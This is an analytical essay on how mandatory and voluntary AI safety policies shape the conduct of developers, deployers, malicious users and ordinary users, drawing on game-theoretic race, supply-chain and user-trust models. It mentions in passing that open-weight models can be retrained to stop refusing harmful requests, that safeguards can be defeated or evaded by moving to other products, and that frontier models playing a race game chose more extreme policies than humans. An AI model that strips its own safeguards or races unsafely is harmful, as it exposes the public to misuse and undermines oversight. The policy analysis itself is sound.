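# Mandatory and voluntary AI safety policies: how each changes what developers, malicious users and ordinary users do

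## What makes a policy binding, and whom it reaches

AI safety policy consists of the laws, standards, promises and guidance that governments and companies use to try to prevent AI from causing harm. An agency or court can punish anyone who disobeys a mandatory policy, while a company that ignores a voluntary one breaks no law. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and that almost 150 became law. The federal government has meanwhile relied on agreements with the companies.

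To compare mandatory and voluntary policies, we need to know how each changes what people do. A law against releasing untested models prevents no harm if developers would have tested anyway, or if attackers switch to another model. Policies also often don't cover the person whose conduct matters most, such as someone trying to make a weapon.

### From pledge to licence

A binding instrument is a rule that a public authority or court can enforce with a penalty, an order or damages. A voluntary instrument is a pledge, standard, code or guidance that carries no legal penalty of its own. A legally backed commitment falls between the two. It is a promise that a company writes for itself and that the law then requires it to publish or keep. In practice, these categories overlap.

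A pledge is the least binding kind of policy. In July 2023, AI companies promised the White House that they would have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers, a practice called red-teaming. The White House published the pledge as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Its model-specific promises applied only to models more powerful than any then released, and the companies meant the pledge to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

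An industry standard is somewhat more binding. For example, AI companies are working on a common protocol for connecting models to outside tools. A firm that ignores it pays no fine, but may sell a product that other firms' software cannot use. Standards can also become more binding over time. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) cites the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Non-compliance came to mean blacklisting in the financial markets, so hardly anyone treated the standards as optional.

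The next type of policy requires a developer to publish its own safety framework, which states the dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Under California's SB 53, a law of this type, the state's attorney general can sue a developer that departs from its framework. But because the developer chooses the wording, a company with a vague framework can satisfy such a law with little effort, and may even have a reason to make the next version vaguer. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, raises this concern in *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, where the first of its minimum conditions for a federal law is that developers alone should not set the safety standards.

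With a fixed safety standard, a public authority sets both the requirement and the penalty for violating it. In banking, for example, national regulators have long enforced minimum capital requirements. For AI, Curl and Rozenshtein say a regulator could, for example, set a maximum error rate for a diagnostic tool.

Under a licensing requirement, the most binding kind of policy, a company may not act until it has permission. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want all frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) to require a licence, which a government body would issue after an audit by approved outside auditors.

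A policy's name is a poor guide to how binding it is. A framework that requires the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, to evaluate each model before release is weaker than a licence if CAISI cannot block the release and the developer may ship once a deadline passes. The requirement then binds developers only as far as CAISI's staff and tools can keep pace, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed of one such proposal. Beier and MacCarthy's scheme has a slightly similar weakness, since audits would count as approved after a set time.

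Self-regulation can also be binding. American securities brokers regulate themselves through FINRA, which writes rules that its members must obey and that the government can change. All the large AI developers except Elon Musk's xAI belong to an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but it lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight, according to an article in Lawfare.

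### The path from developer to user

Four kinds of actor can be involved when an AI model leads to harm. The developer trains a general-purpose model. The deployer, such as a bank, hospital or software firm, adapts the model or builds it into a product. A malicious user sets out to cause harm with AI. An ordinary user does not intend harm but may still cause or suffer it, for instance by acting on bad medical advice from a chatbot.

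Curl and Rozenshtein describe a longer chain, with chip makers, cloud providers and data suppliers before the developer, and online marketplaces and social networks just before the user. One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are both developers and deployers, so Beier and MacCarthy think the legal line between the two is a loophole. They would put the duty on whoever provides the model to the public. This works well for a chatbot but less well when a hospital buys access to a model and builds its own tool, because the hospital then makes choices that the developer never sees.

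Anyone can also download an open-weight model and run it outside the developer's control, without the checks a deployer would have made.

Authorities can enforce a law directly against anyone they can find. Frontier developers are few, rich and easy to identify, so requiring them to test or report is fairly practical. Deployers often already answer to a sector regulator, such as the one for medical devices. Users can face direct duties as well. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish AI-generated intimate images of people who did not consent, and a lawyer must check citations whether they came from a database or a language model. Malicious users are hard to reach, Curl and Rozenshtein explain, because they can automate anonymous accounts and route their traffic through foreign servers. Punishment also comes after the harm, so it is little use if the harm is irreversible.

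An important way for a rule to affect malicious users is indirectly, by requiring a developer to build a safeguard, such as training the model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, or requiring a deployer to verify who its customers are. These measures change what malicious users can do with the product, even if those users obey no rules themselves. The rule prevents harm only if it applies to the relevant developers (coverage), they do what it requires (compliance), the safeguard withstands attempts to defeat it, and the user doesn't simply move to an unrestricted product or place (displacement). A fine can therefore make developers comply and still prevent little harm if the other conditions aren't met.

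Safeguards built into a model also distinguish poorly between harmful and legitimate uses. A model that can write honest marketing copy can use the same skill to write a phishing email, and one that won't discuss virology frustrates vaccine researchers as well as attackers. Rules that apply when people use the model can tell these users apart more easily, but someone then has to monitor what individual users do, which is costly at that scale.

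Tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, traditionally places the duty on the party that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Curl and Rozenshtein show how easily people can dispute which party that is. If a person follows false medical advice from an AI product, the developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, a platform could have labelled the content, and the user could have checked. They suggest that the duty should tend to fall on developers and deployers for system failures, and on the user for deliberate misuse. For catastrophic misuse, that seems to me too lenient on the firms, because the user is the party the courts are least likely to reach in time.

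### When a firm complies

Suppose a firm weighs up a safety requirement purely as a matter of cost. It complies when

p × F + R > C

where p is the probability that the authorities catch a breach, F is the penalty, R is the loss of reputation and custom that the firm expects from a breach, and C is the cost of complying, including any delay.

Suppose compliance costs a firm $10 million, the penalty for a breach is $30 million, and the chance of being caught is 0.2. The expected penalty is then $6 million. If the firm also expects a breach to cost it $5 million in lost reputation and business, the total expected cost is $11 million. That is $1 million more than the cost of compliance, so the firm complies.

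If the same requirement were a voluntary pledge, the legal term, p × F, would be zero and the other terms would stay the same. Breaking the pledge would cost the firm $5 million and keeping it would cost $10 million, so the firm would ignore it. If customers and investors cared more, so that R was $12 million, the firm would keep the pledge even without a law. Whether a voluntary instrument works therefore depends on whether anyone outside the firm notices a breach and takes their money elsewhere.

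(Zero is the penalty that the pledge itself adds. People whom a product injures can still sue, whether or not its maker signed anything.)

Doubling either p or F doubles the expected penalty. Curl and Rozenshtein, drawing on research into criminal deterrence, report that the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity, and infer that governments may gain more from better monitoring than from larger fines. That research is about crime, so applying it to large companies is a guess. One reason to expect a similar result is that a breach hurts a company's reputation only if people find out. Suppose the $5 million reputational cost above is a 0.2 chance of losing $25 million, and that the public learns of a breach whenever the authorities do. Doubling the fine then raises the expected cost of a breach from $11 million to $17 million. Doubling the chance of detection raises it to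 $22 million, because the expected reputational loss doubles along with the expected penalty.

This matters for legally backed commitments, whose penalties can be small. California's law caps the penalty at $1 million, so at a 0.2 chance of detection one such penalty adds $0.2 million to the firm's expected loss. If the duty to publish made breaches easier to spot and raised the chance of detection to 0.5, the expected loss of reputation and business would rise to $12.5 million. The firm would then comply, almost entirely to avoid that loss.

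All of this assumes that someone can observe compliance and is responsible for acting on it. Checking whether a company submitted a model for review is easy, but checking whether its internal practice matches its public promises takes audits, investigations or whistleblowers, and an agency with the legal power, expertise and budget to use them. Without these, p is close to zero and a binding rule has about the same effect as a pledge. Curl and Rozenshtein add that such a rule may be worse than none, because it creates an illusion of oversight and burdens only the firms that obey.

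Delay hurts a firm more when its rivals do not delay, so a rule that covers all of them also removes part of that disadvantage. A national rule cannot remove the disadvantage against foreign competitors. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta objects to pre-release review on these grounds, arguing that a delay of even a month could make the United States lose its lead.

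### Who argued for what in late 2026

The Trump administration's policy is self-regulation. Koonin, in a paper for the Hoover Institution, lists the steps: an executive order in December 2025 that sought to override state AI laws, a call in March 2026 for Congress to pass a uniform national standard, and an order in June 2026 inviting developers to share models with federal evaluators. The June order states that nothing in it authorizes compulsory licensing. The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities followed on 29 September. Six companies signed it, and Donald Trump called it "morally binding".

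The best case for this policy is that nobody yet knows what good safety practice looks like for systems this new. *What Should Be Done*, from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that only real-world experience will show it, just as nobody could have designed the cybersecurity industry when software was first invented. A statute written today would lock in tests that developers might tune their models to pass and that would soon be out of date anyway. A promise is quicker to revise. It could also serve as a trial run for law. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the signatories of the September accord allowed that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think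 tank, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

This is a good argument against detailed technical rules but a weaker one against binding law in general, because a legislature can require outside testing and incident reports without specifying what the testers must look for.

Advocates of binding law object that under self-regulation the same company makes the promise, interprets it and decides whether it has kept it. Brookings wrote in July that "voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard." Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, complains that the September accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. On this view, even responsible conduct is fragile. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* raises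 the concern that when Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of cybersecurity risks, the public was relying on the judgement of a few executives, and a different chief executive might have decided otherwise.

Beier and MacCarthy, also at Brookings, add that law restrains the government too, an argument businesses may find more attractive. They object that the administration used opaque export-control powers to impose a "kill switch" on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, and they want Congress to hold such orders to the same standards as the rest of AI regulation. Their proposed law would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control over AI systems, at least at first.

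Some critics of the accord would keep self-regulation but back it with government power. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) calls for binding enforcement or federal oversight. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, allows self-regulatory bodies only a narrow role.

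The developers are asking for more oversight than the administration is offering. In the summer of 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three want independent outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a single US-led body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models that are too dangerous. They reason that the serious near-term threats, such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, come from a small class of models, so a light regime aimed at that class could address most of the risk. They disagree about how much power the government should have. Amodei wants an agency like the aviation regulator, with the power to block a release.

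Pielemeier and colleagues compared the published positions of five companies:

| Company | Check before release | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | New agency tests models and can block a release that poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm | Yes, with measures such as random assignment to keep assessors independent |
| OpenAI | CAISI becomes the central testing body; no position on whether it could halt a release | Yes, as a requirement of state law |
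| Google | Developer certifies its own model to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Annual, at first on whether the company followed its own process |
| Microsoft (2023 plan) | Regulator licenses the model | Testing tied to the licence |
| Meta | No review; government gets partly trained models and company staff during training | Not mentioned |

These positions are far apart on the scale from pledge to licence, so it is only loosely true that the industry wants regulation. Microsoft and Anthropic are near the licence end. Google's plan is closer to an industry standard under public supervision, and the company's president of global affairs describes the audits as voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026).

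Critics suspect that the companies are proposing standards for their own benefit. The risk is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. Large developers can afford testing more easily than small ones, so rules they help write may also protect them from competition. Brookings called the proposal "obviously self-serving" but still urged governments to accept an enforceable version. A body modelled on FINRA would also be vulnerable to capture. FINRA's public governors must outnumber those from industry, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest gradually pull the board away from public priorities. The problem is harder in AI because most people able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them.

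I think the risk that companies will capture their regulator is a good reason to take care over who appoints the board, who pays the auditors and who may see the results. But it isn't a good reason to prefer self-regulation, because that already lets the industry write and enforce its own rules.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Most of these disagreements are about quantities in the compliance condition or links in the chain from developer to user, and no single kind of evidence covers them all. Formal models show what follows if firms and users respond to incentives in a given way, but not how large the effects are in practice. Audits of company promises show whether firms did what they said, as far as outsiders can tell, but not what the same firms would have done without promising. Cases under new laws are the most direct evidence, but they are recent and few, and the companies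 involved were under other pressures at the time. Older industries offer long records, and sometimes a proper comparison group, but the analogy with AI is doubtful. Field evidence on users records real behaviour, but it covers mainly those malicious users who were detected, and nearly all of it concerns harms far below catastrophe, meaning mass death or comparable loss. Numerical estimates for catastrophes that have not happened come only from expert judgement, so they measure what experts believe.

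## Formal models of races, supply chains and user trust

A firm's costs and losses depend on what rivals and customers do, although the compliance condition treats them as fixed. Game theory studies choices of this kind, where each party's best move depends on the others' moves. The modeller specifies the players, their possible moves and each player's payoff for every combination of moves, then works out which combinations are stable.

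Three kinds of formal model are relevant to mandatory and voluntary policies. The first describes developers racing each other, the second describes a developer and a deployer who work on the same product in turn, and the third describes users deciding whether to trust that product. The payoffs are in arbitrary units because nobody has measured most of these quantities for real companies.

### Developers in a race

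*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing to dominate a market. Each develops either safely throughout or unsafely throughout. Safe development costs c per round and moves at speed 1, while unsafe development avoids that cost and moves at speed s > 1. In each round the two share a small market benefit b in proportion to their speeds. Whoever finishes first takes a large prize B, which they split if they tie. With probability p_r, an unsafe developer suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained.

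In their main example a safe developer takes 100 rounds to finish, the prize is 10,000, b is 4, c is 1 and s is 1.5. If the probability of disaster is 0.6, a developer's average payoff per round is:

| Developer's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 61.0 | 30.8 |

The two developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by being unsafe, whatever the other does, but both earn less when both are unsafe (30.8 each) than when both are safe (51 each).

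The result changes with the level of risk. Because the prize is so much larger than b and c, those two can be ignored in working out where. Two safe developers each average B/2W per round, where W is the number of rounds a safe developer needs. Two unsafe developers finish sooner but may lose everything, so each averages (1 - p_r) × s × B/2W. The safe pair does better when (1 - p_r) × s is below 1, that is, when

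p_r > 1 - 1/s

For s = 1.5 this threshold is about 0.33.

What developers would jointly prefer can differ from what they end up doing. Han and colleagues assume a population of developers who tend to copy whoever is earning more. In a large population, the strategy that spreads is roughly the one that earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. A safe developer gets B/2W against a safe rival and almost nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets (1 - p_r) × s × B/W against a safe rival and half that against an unsafe one. Adding these up, safety spreads when (1 - p_r) × 3s is below 1, that is, when

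p_r > 1 - 1/(3s)

For s = 1.5 this is about 0.78.

The two thresholds create three zones. Above 0.78, unsafe development is so dangerous to the developer that safety spreads without any rule. Below 0.33, developers are better off being unsafe and choose to be. Only the zone between 0.33 and 0.78 needs governing, because developers there would be better off if all were safe but drift into being unsafe.

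The same payoffs also split the middle zone at a risk of 1 - 1/(2s), or about 0.67. Below that point, a developer gains by cutting corners even when its rival is safe, so a penalty is needed to stop it. In the upper part of the zone, a developer prefers to stay safe as long as its rival does, and cuts corners only for fear that the rival will. At a risk of 0.75, for example, a developer with a safe rival earns 51 by being safe and 38 by being unsafe. Here, being able to see what the rival is doing might be enough to keep both safe, and a voluntary instrument without sanctions is most likely to work.

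Punishing all unsafe development leaves developers worse off in the low-risk zone. At a risk of 0.1, two unsafe developers have an average payoff of 69.3 each, and forcing them to be safe reduces this to 51, a loss of about a quarter. In the simulations, punishment that was effective and easy to impose did make developers safe across much of this zone, against their joint interest. To avoid this, a regulator would have to know the risk and the speed advantage in advance, which is hard for a new technology.

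This argument against blanket regulation depends heavily on whose welfare counts. In the model, a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk, so a 30% chance of disaster can count as low risk. If each disaster also harmed outsiders nine times as much as it harmed the developer, the threshold below which unsafe development is collectively better would be ten times lower, at about 3%. The public might also gain from faster progress, which would raise the threshold. For catastrophic harm, where nearly all the loss falls on outsiders, the low-risk zone could almost disappear.

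#### Commitments with sanctions

Han and colleagues model an alternative to punishing every unsafe developer, in which developers can agree to be safe before the race begins. The agreement holds only if both developers sign. If one signs and then cuts corners, either the other developer or an outside institution imposes a sanction that slows it down. A developer that never signs is not punished for being unsafe.

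In the simulations, this gave the best outcome for the developers in all three zones. When risk was low, most refused to sign and acted unsafely. In the lower part of the middle zone, the most successful developers signed, acted safely with other signers and unsafely with everyone else, and punished cheats. At higher risks, most developers acted safely without signing.

The agreement works because signatories act safely only with each other. A developer that refuses to sign can't exploit a safe rival, because its rival will be unsafe too. Each developer therefore chooses between both being safe, for a payoff of 51 minus a small cost of making the agreement, and both being unsafe. At a risk of 0.6, the payoff when both are unsafe is only 30.8, so the developer signs. It doesn't sign at a risk of 0.1, where that payoff rises to 69.3. The regulator doesn't have to estimate the risk, because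 developers decide for themselves whether to sign.

But the developers have to learn it, and in the model they learn by watching which rivals prosper. That is plausible for product failures that happen often, but it can't work for a catastrophe that happens once. Frontier developers also have only a few rivals to copy.

The sanction matters even more. In the example it cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, so the cheat falls behind its honest partner. When punishing harmed the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survived. With no sanction at all, a developer could sign, cut corners and collect 61 instead of 51. Signing is voluntary in the model, but the commitment is binding once made. The pledge companies made to the White House in July 2023 had no such sanction, and most similar pledges have none. The model therefore supports enforceable contracts, and perhaps legally backed commitments,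 but it is weak evidence for such pledges.

#### When a disaster hurts both firms

A newer model drops the assumption that a disaster hurts only the firm that caused it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop capabilities, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Once the leading firm's capabilities pass what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh ask when firms would slow down without government intervention.

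The two patterns compared are racing and "pacing", where the leader waits for safety research to catch up. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, only pacing lasts. In between, either pattern can persist, so which one occurs depends on what each firm expects its rival to do.

Their formulas also show how much risk profit-seeking firms would accept. Suppose that the rate of disaster is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. Both firms then earn more by racing than by pacing if that rate is below

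(1 - g) × (growth in profits from racing)

where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the top speed of development. If racing would make both firms' profits grow by 4% a year and g is one half, the threshold is 2% a year. At 1.9% a year, the chance of disaster within ten years of racing is about 17%, and the firms would still prefer to race even if they could make a perfectly enforceable deal with each other. Agreements among companies solve the problem of not trusting a rival. They don't make the companies count losses that fall on everyone else, which is a strong reason for a public authority to set the level of safety.

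Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep new capabilities hidden until they deploy them. The longer a capability stays hidden, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the harder pacing is to sustain. A duty to disclose internal models could therefore help voluntary restraint last.

#### People playing the race game

People often don't respond to their payoffs as game theory assumes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a similar race in pairs, online and for money. A safe move advanced a player by one step and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. A winner who had made unsafe moves risked losing everything. The risk rose with the number of unsafe moves, up to a maximum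 of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The researchers had predicted that people facing a maximum risk of 90% would play more safely than those facing 60%, but they found no significant difference. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk didn't predict unsafe play either. The other player's last move did. Among players who were level with their rival and had last moved safely, the odds of an unsafe move were 80 to 90% higher if the rival had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead.

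These last findings are correlations from an exploratory analysis. The players were members of the public in a game lasting a few minutes, with no board or engineers to answer to. Still, the findings fit the race model's main point that a firm's safety depends on what it believes its rivals are doing. They also suggest that raising a firm's own losses from an accident may improve its safety less than expected if its rivals are visibly cutting corners.

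### Developers and deployers

A race model ends when a developer finishes its product. In practice, a deployer may then do more safety work, such as adding filters or testing the model on medical questions. A rule can apply to either company, and *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies what happens when it applies to only one of them.

The developer moves first and raises the product's safety from zero to β0, at a cost of c0 × β0². The deployer then raises it to β1, at a cost of c1 × (β1 - β0)². Each further bit of safety therefore costs more than the last. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is r × β1, and the developer gets a share δ of it. The profits are:

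Developer: δ × r × β1 - c0 × β0²

Deployer: (1 - δ) × r × β1 - c1 × (β1 - β0)²

A regulator can set a minimum level of safety, or floor, for either company or both. The model assumes that nobody sells a product that breaks the rule, though a company may pull out if it would make a loss.

For example, if both costs are 1, r is 2 and the companies split revenue equally, an extra unit of safety brings each company one unit of revenue. With no rule, the deployer and the developer each add safety until any more would cost them more than it brings in, which happens at 0.5. The product's total safety is then 1.0, and each company makes a profit of 1 - 0.25 = 0.75.

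Now suppose that a regulator sets a floor of 0.9 for the deployer alone. The product's safety then falls from 1.0 to 0.9, because the developer no longer has a good reason to contribute. Without the rule, if the developer supplied nothing, the deployer would stop at 0.5 and the developer would get only 0.5 in revenue. With the rule, the deployer has to reach 0.9 by itself. That costs it 0.81 and leaves a profit of 0.09, which is still better than pulling out. The developer therefore gets 0.9 for supplying nothing, which is more than the 0.75 it gets by contributing.

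The formulas give these results for other rules, with the same costs and revenue:

| Rule | Developer supplies | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Deployer must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Deployer must reach 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Developer must reach 0.6 and deployer 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

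In this example, any floor on the deployer between 0.75 and 1.0 makes the product less safe. A floor below 0.75 changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by relying on it. A floor above 1.0 raises safety, although the developer takes all the profit. A floor is "weak" here if it is below the level of safety that the companies would have reached anyway. A regulator who writes a rule slightly below current good practice, hoping to catch only the worst firms, sets a floor in the range that makes the product less safe.

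Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor of this kind exists for any fixed split of revenue that gives both companies a share. The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer's share is larger. In the example, a developer with less than a fifth of the revenue would keep contributing despite a floor of 0.9, because it saves little by stopping.

In the full model, the two companies also bargain over the split once they know the rule. The deployer can then demand a larger share in return for the extra work, but this doesn't remove the problem. In an example where safety would be 0.5 without a rule, a floor of 0.49 still lowered safety when the companies chose the split that maximised their joint profit. Simulations with three other standard ways of bargaining gave the same result.

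#### Why companies might want floors on both

Everyone is better off in the last row of the table than with no rule. The product is safer and both companies earn more, because customers pay for the extra safety and the companies share its cost.

The two companies can't reach those levels by a simple promise. If both agree to them and the developer supplies its 0.6, the deployer can raise its profit from 0.84 to 0.85 by stopping at 1.1 instead of 1.2. That leaves the developer with 0.74, slightly less than if it had never made the agreement, so if it expects this, it won't supply 0.6 in the first place. A binding floor on both companies keeps the deployer from cutting back. Laufer and colleagues prove that small increases in both floors can always leave both companies better off in this version of the model, and they suggest that this may be why some firms ask for regulation.

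That explanation makes the companies' calls for regulation a little less suspicious, but it doesn't rule out regulatory capture. In the table, the developer most prefers a strict floor that applies only to the deployer.

A contract between the two companies could in principle have the same effect as the double floor. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which several competing firms build on one provider's model and bear all the costs of its unsafe behaviour. The firms can train a safer model themselves or pay the provider for more safety training. How well this would work in practice depends on whether a deployer can verify the safety work it has paid for. A hospital can check whether a chatbot invents drug doses, but it can't easily check how carefully the developer tested for bioweapons risks.

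#### How far the backfiring result applies

The result has some bearing on American policy. PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* points out that states have mostly focused on uses of AI in areas such as hiring, healthcare and insurance, while the federal government has focused on frontier developers. Because the federal approach is self-regulation, the US has the arrangement that can backfire, in which deployers face binding rules and developers mostly don't. Laws like California's SB 53 are exceptions.

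Two assumptions limit this result. The first is that customers pay for safety. If they didn't, neither company would supply any without a rule, so a floor could not make things worse. Customers do pay for a chatbot that gets drug doses right, but they have much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon. Weak rules against catastrophic misuse are therefore less likely to backfire, mainly because they have less voluntary effort to displace.

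The other assumption is that the deployer can make up for whatever the developer leaves out. In an article in Fast Company Middle East, Laufer gives the example of a company that builds an application for clinical notes and does more safety work because the model's developer does less. That company can add checks on its own output, but it can't remove dangerous material from the training data. Where only the developer can do the work, a minimum safety standard for deployers may be impossible to meet, and it makes sense to put the duty on the developer.

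### Users and regulators

Customers who pay for safety have to be able to recognise it, and a minimum safety standard works only if someone enforces it. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators together, and allows for regulators who make little effort to enforce the rules.

A user chooses whether to adopt an AI product. The user benefits from a safe product, benefits less or is harmed if it is unsafe, and neither gains nor loses by not adopting. A developer earns money when users adopt its product and pays extra to make it safe. If the product is unsafe and the regulator enforces the rules, the developer pays a penalty. The regulator gets funding when users adopt, and pays to enforce the rules and punish offenders.

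In the basic version of the model, a self-interested regulator never enforces the rules, because enforcement costs money and the regulator receives its funding either way. The size of the penalty therefore makes no difference, and developers have no reason to pay for safety. Users adopt the unsafe product if it is still useful to them and otherwise avoid AI altogether. Alalawi and colleagues count private auditors as well as government agencies as regulators, so the same problem applies to plans that rely on approved outside auditors.

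One solution is for the government to reward regulators for each offender they catch. This helps, but the effect may not last. Once regulators enforce the rules, developers comply, so regulators have nobody left to catch and earn no reward. Enforcement lapses and unsafe products return, which makes enforcement worthwhile again. In some simulations this cycle continued indefinitely.

A better solution in the model is for users to trust AI only when the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that doesn't enforce the rules then loses its funding, because nobody adopts AI. With funding of 4 and an enforcement cost of 0.5, enforcement pays for itself once an eighth of users behave this way, even if every developer complies. With an enforcement cost of 5, it doesn't pay for itself even if all users behave this way, unless the reward for catching offenders covers the difference. Testing frontier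 models is expensive and needs scarce staff, so Alalawi and colleagues recommend building up the government's own capacity and subsidising good evaluators.

The link between adoption and funding is doubtful, since a legislature usually sets an agency's budget. Even without that link, the chance that a regulator catches a breach depends on what it gains from looking, so a law that sets a large fine without addressing the regulator's incentives may have little effect.

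#### Trust as less checking

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) look more closely at users in *Trust or Check?*, defining trust as checking less often. Checking can mean verifying a chatbot's answer or looking up an auditor's rating of the system, and it always takes the user some effort. Some users in the model adopt without ever checking, some never adopt, and some check every time and stop using a product that turns out to be unsafe. Others check at first and then less often, some once they trust the developer and some once they have given up on it.

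In the model's numerical example, checking by users and penalties can substitute for each other. A developer earns 4 per round from a user who adopts, making the product safe costs 0.5, and the penalty for an unsafe product is 0.1. If the user never checks, being unsafe is more profitable, earning the developer 3.9 per round instead of 3.5. If the user checks, an unsafe developer makes one sale and then loses the customer, which averages 0.39 per round over ten rounds. If every user adopts at first, safety becomes more profitable once about 11% of them check. The loss of customers then deters the developer from being unsafe, even though the legal penalty is only a fifth of the cost of safety.

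But this deterrence tends to weaken once it works. When developers are safe, users who check gain nothing from it and do worse than users who don't. Other users copy those who don't check, until so few check that developers start to neglect safety again. In the simulations, developers still settled on safety when checking reduced a user's payoff only slightly. When it reduced the payoff by 0.5, they swung between safe and unsafe. When it reduced the payoff by 1, a quarter of the benefit of a safe product, most users ended up avoiding AI and developers stopped being safe.

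A penalty larger than the cost of safety breaks this cycle, because developers then do better by being safe even if users never check. Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe AI becomes widely used only if penalties exceed the extra cost of safety and checking stays easy enough for users to do it at least occasionally. Unsafe developers in the model always pay the penalty, so the comparable figure for a real law is its expected penalty. California's law caps a fine at $1 million, so a single fine is too small to meet the penalty condition for any developer that would save more than that by skipping the safety work.

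The penalty alone doesn't guarantee a good result. If unsafe AI harms its users, a market where no users adopt AI and no developers make it safe is also stable, however high the penalty, because a developer with no customers gains nothing from safety. It is easier to leave that state when checking whether AI is safe takes little effort, so published audits and incident reports are useful even where the law is strict.

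This applies mostly to harms that users can see for themselves. By using a chatbot, an ordinary user can discover that it gives bad legal advice, but not that it would help someone else make a pathogen, and most users would lose nothing personally if it did. Market pressure from users to prevent catastrophic misuse is therefore likely to be weak, and the penalty has to provide nearly all of developers' incentive to prevent it.

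#### Language models as players

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had language models play the users, developers and regulators from Alalawi and colleagues' game. In single-round games, letting users judge the regulator by its reputation made agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o more trusting and more compliant, but had the opposite effect on agents based on Mistral Large. Playing ten rounds changed the results again. Newer models are also imperfect stand-ins for people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier models follow more extreme policies than human players in the race game. These simulations suggest how AI agents might behave if companies or agencies let them make such decisions, but they are poor evidence of how people respond to regulation.

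### What the models leave out

Most race models assume that the winner takes nearly everything. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this research, argues that AI development need not work this way. Companies can share safety benchmarks, test each other's models or agree to share extraordinary profits. If several developers can prosper at once, each loses less by coming second, and the dilemma is weaker than in the tables above.

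Both user-trust models leave out malicious users, a more serious omission for catastrophic harm. In both, an unsafe product is worth no more to a user than a safe one. That is reasonable for ordinary users, but someone who wants help with a cyberattack will prefer a product that doesn't refuse. Their spending rewards unsafe developers, and better public information about safety would help them find those developers. The models also measure success by the average behaviour of large populations. A market in which 99% of users choose safe products therefore counts as a success, even if the remaining 1% includes the person who causes a catastrophe. We would need empirical evidence, not just these models, to know whether malicious users move to less restricted products.

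The supply-chain model has a related gap, because it assumes that the deployer can add to the developer's safety work but can't undo any of it. In practice, someone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. If that is easy, raising the minimum safety required of developers may do little to stop a determined attacker, even when developers comply fully.

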